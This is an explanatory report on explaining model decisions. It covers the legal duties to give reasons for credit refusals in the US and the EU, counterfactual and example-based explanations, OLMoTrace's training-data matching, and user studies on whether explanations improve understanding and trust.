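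However, vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organizations, describes complaints from people who wanted to know why their rating had fallen although their finances had not changed. An additive formula shows how the current points add up, but explaining the change requires a comparison with the old formula.

### What lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the main rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

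The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It has to disclose "age of automobile", for example, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The lender also can't just list the key factors behind a credit agency's score, because the applicant is entitled to the reasons for the lender's own decision. If an application passes the automated score and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

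But the CFPB doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. So the applicant in the example could receive a notice that lists only "length of credit history" and "credit card use", with no values, points or reference group.

These rules restrict which scores a lender can use for a network. SHAP with conditional averages can give a nonzero score to a feature the network ignores, if that feature is correlated with one it uses. A notice based on that score would probably break the rules, because it would list a factor that had no effect on the decision.

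In guidance issued in 2022, the CFPB advised that the notice requirements apply equally to "black-box" models that lenders may not understand, according to the law firm Venable (2023). Its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that the checklist on the bureau's sample forms is sufficient only if the reasons on it are specific and were the principal reasons for the lender's decision. The bureau withdrew both documents on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

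The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B, and the official commentary on reasons makes no exception for complex models. The bureau amended the regulation effective July 21, 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists only changes to the rules on discrimination, on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programs. As of December 2026, a lender that uses a network therefore still seems to owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, but it can no longer rely on the withdrawn circulars for how to provide them.

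European Union law requires more explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), summarizes the ruling in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell them how much different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

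A notice that lists only "credit card use" would probably fail this test, because it doesn't explain how the lender used the data. The lender could write: "We considered your card use, which was 80%, and your credit history, which was two years long. If your card use had been 30% or less, you would have passed."

The EU's AI Act adds another right, but its current status is less clear. *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system in the act's Annex III, if they significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's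 creditworthiness count as high-risk.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including those that classify systems as high-risk, to December 2, 2027. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the act's general application date stayed the same. Article 86 therefore formally applies, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which does not yet apply. It is uncertain whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. Even after that, the act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly.

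Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For consumer loans, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) may do so. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the directive gives consumers the right to get a clear explanation, express their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states have had to apply it since November 20, 2026, though a borrower's actual position depends on national law. For now, this directive and the data protection ruling seem to give borrowers a more reliable basis for demanding an explanation than Article 86 does.

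### Ranked reasons, counterfactuals and similar cases

US notices usually explain decisions with ranked reasons. These identify features for people to look at, but don't show whether changing them would have altered the decision. If the applicant had been 30 points short instead of 20, the contributions in the table would be the same, but neither an average history, which adds 21 points, nor average card use, which adds 20, would have been enough alone.

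A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. For the regression, the gains from the two features have to make up the shortfall:

0.4 × reduction in card use + 3 × additional years ≥ 20

The applicant could have passed with card use of 30%, or with a history six years and eight months longer. One more year of history combined with card use of 37.5% would also have been enough. The lender doesn't need a reference applicant, but does have to choose which of the many possible changes to present. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the lender compares a percentage point of card use with an extra year of history. The most helpful change to present is usually one the applicant can make, which here is reducing card use.

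The applicant may read a counterfactual as a promise. "We would have approved you" applies to the current model and pass mark, and the lender may change both before the next application. A change the applicant makes can also affect several features at once. If the applicant pays off the cards with a new loan, the model may subtract points for the additional debt. If the counterfactual mentions only card use, the applicant has no chance to notice a mistake in the recorded credit history.

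Finding a counterfactual for a network requires a search, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. The search may find a quirk of the network, such as approval at 61% card use but refusal at 60% and 62%, so the lender should test nearby values before recommending a change.

Explanations can also use similar past cases, as the Cook County Assessor's Office does with comparable home sales. A lender could show how applicants with similar features fared, which may help someone judge whether the lender treated them consistently. But similarity depends on the units. One past applicant had the same history as the refused applicant but card use of 60%, and another had the same card use but a history of five years. In raw numbers, the 3-year difference in history looks smaller than the 20% difference in card use, but in points it is larger, at 9 compared with 8.

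Similar past cases don't show which feature mattered most, and they may not be the ones that influenced the model most. A lender that wants to show influential past loans has to compute deletion effects. Other people's loans are private, unlike many home sales, so the lender would also have to disguise them.

The best explanation for a refused applicant is probably a short list of reasons with the recorded values, plus one or two tested counterfactuals. The applicant can use the list to check the data and the counterfactuals to decide what to change.

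### How OLMoTrace finds source passages

The most familiar way to explain a language model's answer is to show a source passage. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a model's entire training data for passages with the same wording as the model's answer. It works with OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens in total.

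The tool processes an answer as follows:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, can't start or end in the middle of a word, and can't be part of a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch. If there are more, choose ten at random.
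4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the search formula based on shared words, using the user's question and the whole answer as the query. Colors mark high, medium and low relevance.

To measure how distinctive a stretch is, the tool multiplies the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A lower product means a more distinctive stretch. Three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the text give 10⁻⁹, while five that each make up a fiftieth give 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the tool ranks the shorter stretch higher. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest stretches, but this led to less relevant documents.

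Scanning trillions of tokens for each answer would take too long, so the developers build an index in advance. It lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match starting at a given word in the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the index. One of the two neighboring entries must begin with the longest match. For example, if the answer contains "the tower was built for" and the neighboring entries are "the tower was blue" and "the tower was built in", the longest match is "the tower was built".

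A binary search through 4.6 trillion sorted entries takes about 42 steps, and the tool can run the searches for all starting words at the same time. In a test on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds. The system needs 40 terabytes of fast storage but no GPUs.

The researchers also tested whether the top documents were relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. GPT-4o also rated documents, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. The researchers used GPT-4o's ratings to improve the settings, which raised its average for the top five from 1.28 to 1.50. Because they chose the settings using these ratings, the improvement may be somewhat smaller for human readers. The ratings also measure whether a document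 is on the same topic, which doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

In one example, OLMoTrace found a statement from the model's answer about Seattle's Space Needle, that the tower was built for the 1962 World Fair, word for word in the training data. Users can often open the original web page to check the context. In another example, a phrase in the model's Tolkien-style story also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits. In a third, a calculation in the model's answer to a competition math problem appeared in the data used for the model's later training.

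### Why a match doesn't prove influence

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model produced them because of that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The tool compares the answer with the training documents and never uses the model's parameters, so it would find the same documents if a person had written exactly the same answer.

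The model may have learned a phrase from thousands of copies, but the tool shows the user at most ten of them, chosen at random. Or it may have put common words together without learning the phrase from any particular document. A document that states the same fact in different words may have had a large influence, but the tool won't find it unless some of its wording matches.

Long and unusual matches between a model's output and its training data are stronger evidence of copying, since a model is unlikely to produce a rare 40-word sentence by chance. But establishing influence would still require removing all the copies from the training data and retraining the model.

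OLMoTrace is still useful for finding out what the model could have seen. Unlike an influence function, it gives a definite answer within seconds, though to a narrower question.

### Sources that support an answer and sources that caused it

A source that lets a reader confirm an answer didn't necessarily cause it, and a source that caused an answer may not support it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a bridge opened, and a search tool adds a page to the prompt that gives the year as 1932. The chatbot answers "1932" with a probability of 96%. Without the page, the probability is still 95%, because the model learned the date in training. The page supports the answer but hardly influenced it. The user then asks what the bridge cost, and the chatbot answers "4 million dollars" because it misread a page about a nearby ferry. Removing that page lowers the probability of that answer from 80%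 to 3%. The page caused the answer, even though it is not evidence of what the bridge cost.

A person can check whether a page supports the answer by comparing the two, without access to the model. Testing whether a page in the prompt caused the answer requires removing the page and running the model again, which ContextCite does systematically. If several pages give the same date, the test also has to remove them together.

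Timing can rule out some causes. When a search tool finds a page before the model answers, the page may or may not have influenced the answer. When a tool searches the web only after the model has answered, as the "double-check" feature in Google's Gemini app does, that search can't have influenced the answer. The page it finds can still support the answer, and the model may have been trained on an older copy. Citations written by the model are part of its output, so they don't prove which pages it used.

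For training data, support and influence can lead to quite different documents, as Chang and colleagues' comparison of BM25 and TrackStar showed.

A tool can show users sources that support an answer or sources that influenced it, and the right choice depends on what the user wants to do. A student checking a date needs a page that supports it, whether or not the model used that page. A developer trying to fix a false answer needs to know which sources caused it, and a publisher who wants to be paid for its influence on a model needs evidence of that influence. A tool that shows both kinds of source should label them separately, for example "This page gives the same date" and "The answer changed when we removed this page".

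## Do explanations of influence help people?

An accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers usually show some people a model's output with an explanation and others the output alone. They then measure how much people trust the model, or how well they predict it, notice its mistakes or make their own decisions. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a homeowner who can work out the assessor's estimate from the coefficients may still not notice that the estimate is absurd.

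### A regression with visible coefficients

A linear regression should be the easiest model to explain, because its coefficients describe it completely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated apartment prices on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a regression. In the main design, some participants had a model with two features, bathrooms and square footage, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the other half saw only the model's estimates. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two models gave almost identical estimates, so differences between the groups must have come from how the researchers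 presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then priced 12 new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed its estimate, saw the estimate, and gave their own price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing their model's estimates. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model, but they followed its estimates no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price.

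One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its estimate. People who could see the coefficients had all the information they needed to notice this, but their own estimates were closer to the model's inflated one than those of people who couldn't see them. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

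In the third experiment, people gave their own price before they learned about the model and could then revise it. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's estimate − first price|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees an estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the large errors.

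Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference. The first is that the number on the screen may have influenced people's prices. In the first two experiments, people set their price with their guess of the model's estimate still visible, so those who could predict the model well were looking at a number that was too high. The second is that the coefficients may have drawn attention away from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw coefficients still corrected the errors less, which favors the second explanation. When people saw a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected the estimates more, and the gap between the groups essentially disappeared.

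Coefficients can still help someone find a model's errors. The researchers used them to design the apartment with three bathrooms, which they could tell the model would overvalue. An auditor has time to reason this way, but someone pricing a dozen apartments in a row may not. But in the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's estimates, and their own prices were the least accurate of all the groups with a model.

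### Predicting a model that reads text

A linear model with a coefficient for every word is much harder for people to predict than one with two features. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a logistic regression and the neural network BERT to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Both models were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

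In the study, 173 crowd workers, about 25 per group, practiced on 20 reviews and took a test on ten. For each review, they guessed the model's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. During practice, most groups saw the influential words highlighted after guessing, but no group saw highlights during the test.

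| Model | Explanation during practice | Correct guesses of the verdict | Drop in confidence during the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Surrogate regression | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Surrogate regression and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

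None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. For the logistic regression, however, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.1 to 6.7 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The editing results are more encouraging. People who practiced with the coefficients and 40 most telling words from the surrogate regression, which was trained to imitate BERT's predictions, lowered BERT's confidence by more than twice as much as people without an explanation. LIME and Integrated Gradients made no significant difference in the test. One likely reason is that a list of words applies to every review, so people can remember it, while a highlight applies only to the review they are reading. Editing is also easier than guessing BERT's prediction, because people need to find only a few of the words that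 matter, while the prediction depends on the combined effect of all of them.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output from five features and their scores. When the scores had signs, all the students who saw them added up the scores, often considering only the largest. This works because the scores sum to the prediction minus a baseline, but it lets people work out the prediction from the scores without learning anything about the model. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the highlights until people had guessed. When the scores showed only the size of each influence, some students looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the feature values. Others became confused and stopped using the scores.

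The best form of explanation also depends on the model. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people used a surrogate regression's weights, a decision tree, or both to predict the outputs of two neural networks. The weights helped most for a network that rates wine, where the features act roughly linearly, and the tree helped most for one that classifies mushrooms. With either explanation, people found it harder to flip the prediction by changing a feature than to predict the output. This is a good reason for a lender to calculate counterfactuals for applicants instead of expecting applicants to work them out from a list of weights.

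### Do more correct scores bring more understanding?

Developers of feature scores compete to match a model's behavior more closely, assuming that users will then understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants, all with university degrees, learned to predict the output of a simulated classifier. Each case was a jagged curve that belonged to class A if a certain stretch contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. The curves also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the relevant stretch.

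For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only part of the right stretch. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Afterward, they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
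| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a heatmap with 70% overlap was barely more useful than one with 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Even with perfect heatmaps, some people predicted very well while others did little better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

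Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how accurately they predicted only in the group with perfect heatmaps. This is a problem for developers who rely on satisfaction surveys, because users of real feature scores rarely know whether the scores are correct.

Because the task was artificial, nobody could rely on prior knowledge, but this also limits the conclusions. Baer and colleagues didn't use a real model, and a shifted highlight is only one kind of error. A feature score with the wrong sign could mislead people in a different way, so the drop between 85% and 70% probably doesn't mark a general threshold. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports other evidence that a bad explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment with 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers, uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's output.

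### Choosing the better of two models

A developer may use feature scores to decide which model to trust. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave this task to 796 Mechanical Turk workers. In each of ten rounds, the workers compared two models that predict Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

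The workers saw bar charts of each model's most important features. Depending on the group, the bars showed SHAP scores, lasso regression coefficients or the coefficients of a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A fourth group unknowingly saw a placebo, bars of random length. The researchers also used two versions of the data, a dense one with 19 numeric features and a sparse one that added eight more features, most of them categorical.

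| Explanation | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Ridge regression was the best explanation for the dense data but the worst for the sparse data, where SHAP did best. So the study doesn't support a general rule that simple models are easier to judge.

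The placebo group saw random bars, which contain no information, yet chose correctly 60% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. That strategy would be right in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the results. SHAP's 69.5% is a gain of only 9 points over random bars, but without a placebo it would look like a gain of about 20 points over guessing.

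### Better decisions or more agreement?

Many explanations are meant to help people make better decisions. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group received no explanation, and a second received feature importance scores. A third received point counterfactuals, which give a single new value for each feature, and a fourth received interval counterfactuals, which give a range.

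In the first part of the experiment, people saw the model's estimate and then gave their own. Only those with interval counterfactuals were significantly more accurate than the group without explanations. In the second part, people predicted the model's estimate without help, and no group did better than another. In the third, they chose between their own estimate and the model's before seeing the model's. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

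The results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that interval explanations are clearly superior to the other types, because the differences between the explanation types weren't statistically significant. In the first part, the estimated improvement on the statistical model's scale was 0.164 for intervals, which was significant, and 0.123 for points, which narrowly wasn't, but the two estimates are close.

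The interval group's better estimates may not reflect better understanding of the model either. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, so anything that moved them closer to its estimates would have improved their accuracy. To show that an explanation improves judgment, an experiment has to find that people follow the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

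Other studies have found that explanations can make people agree with a model more often without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. The explanations didn't change people's accuracy, but people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw it alone. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence. A developer who wants to know whether feature scores improve decisions should therefore compare them with a confidence score as well as with no explanation.

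### Trust in a discriminatory model

Many studies only ask people how much they trust a model. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust. Such ratings don't show whether people understood the model or whether it deserved their trust.

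Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that clearly didn't deserve trust. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam for lawyers and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

The researchers divided 83 people into three groups. Everyone saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. On top of this, the third group saw charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of the three most similar candidates in the training data. All of this information was correct.

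People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They followed its wrong predictions more often and reported more trust in it than the first group did. Both groups with extra information also rated the model as fairer on race. Ratings of gender bias and of the model's overall ethics didn't differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came close.

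The similar training cases are especially relevant to explanations by example. The researchers chose them by the distance between their features, not by their influence on the model. They also deliberately showed whether each similar candidate had actually passed, instead of what the model predicted. Many Black men in the data had passed, so their profiles made the model look reasonable. Showing the predictions would have revealed that the model predicted every one of them would fail.

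The experiment shows that correct information can lead people to support a bad model if it leaves out what the model uses. It doesn't show that feature scores mislead people, because Correll and colleagues intentionally left them out. Accurate scores would have shown that only race and gender mattered. The groups were small, and the third group received several additions at once, so the effect of the similar cases alone is unknown.

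### Telling people about a model's limits

If extra detail can make users trust a model too much, an obvious remedy is to tell them where it fails. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who had no particular expertise. Participants rated a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map made with Integrated Gradients.

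Participants first read one of five introductions to the model. The shortest had no examples. Three others showed predictions that the model was confident about, predictions it was unconfident about, or one of each. The last also warned that small distortions, such as a slight blur or rotation, could greatly change the predictions. Compared with the shortest introduction, the one with the warning shifted people's trust in individual predictions, though not consistently across the analyses. It had no clear effect on their general trust in the system. Whether the model was confident or unconfident about the examples made no difference.

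The researchers also compared people's ratings with the model's performance on the cases they saw. The gap between the two didn't shrink over the 15 cases. For trust in individual predictions, the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, while the introductions explained only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people seem to notice differences in the model's performance. But part of the 31% could come from differences in the model's accuracy alone. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70%, the gap would still differ between a set where the model was 60% accurate and one where it was 80% accurate. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so people probably adjusted their trust much less than you would expect from the 31%.

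All participants saw the same kinds of score and map, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the saliency map helped. For each case, participants also rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. These ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so questionnaires may barely distinguish between such judgments.

### How much these experiments say about real users

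Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or students who were new to the task. In the larger studies that report times, a typical session lasted 12 to 34 minutes. Some studies paid bonuses for good answers, but no participant was buying a real apartment or checking a real patient for melanoma. People with more at stake might study an explanation more carefully. Experts might notice errors that laypeople miss, or they might ignore the explanation because they already have an opinion.

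None of these experiments explained a decision about the participants, so the results provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps a refused loan applicant spot a mistake in the recorded data.

The negative results still weaken claims that an explanation makes a model understandable to anyone. If people can't predict a model's output immediately after practicing with its coefficients, an applicant is unlikely to learn how the model works from a notice that lists four reasons.

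### What developers want from training data attribution

Researchers have done much less work on how people use attribution to training examples. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care and human resources. None of them had heard of training data attribution. Those who only used finished systems generally lacked the interest or the time to examine the training data. Those who built models cared a great deal about it, because faulty data caused many of their problems.

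The researchers then surveyed 31 model developers, who tried out a mock debugging tool. It showed them a misclassified bird photo and a wrong credit prediction, together with training examples that might explain each error. They could choose how many examples to see, from one to ten, and how to define influence. Nobody chose to see just one example, although most attribution methods score examples one at a time. Ten, the maximum, accounted for 64% of the choices, so some developers might have wanted even more. They were divided on the definition of influence:

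| Influence defined as the effect of | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Giving the example more weight | 39% |
| Removing the example | 38% |
| Changing its label | 23% |

Training noise and masking between near-duplicates are also statistical reasons to prefer groups. Developers themselves said they preferred groups because several examples gave them a better overview of the error, and because they wanted to be sure that fixing one error wouldn't make the model worse elsewhere.

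Developers wanted to take different actions depending on what they thought had gone wrong. Many suspected that the training data lacked variety and wanted to collect more. Scores for existing examples can't directly identify missing ones, so even a perfect deletion score wouldn't be enough to decide what to collect.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, and some developers found the tool unfamiliar. More importantly, the survey measured which information developers preferred, not whether it helped them fix a model. No later trial seems to have tested whether influence scores for training examples help people find a model's faults or make better decisions.
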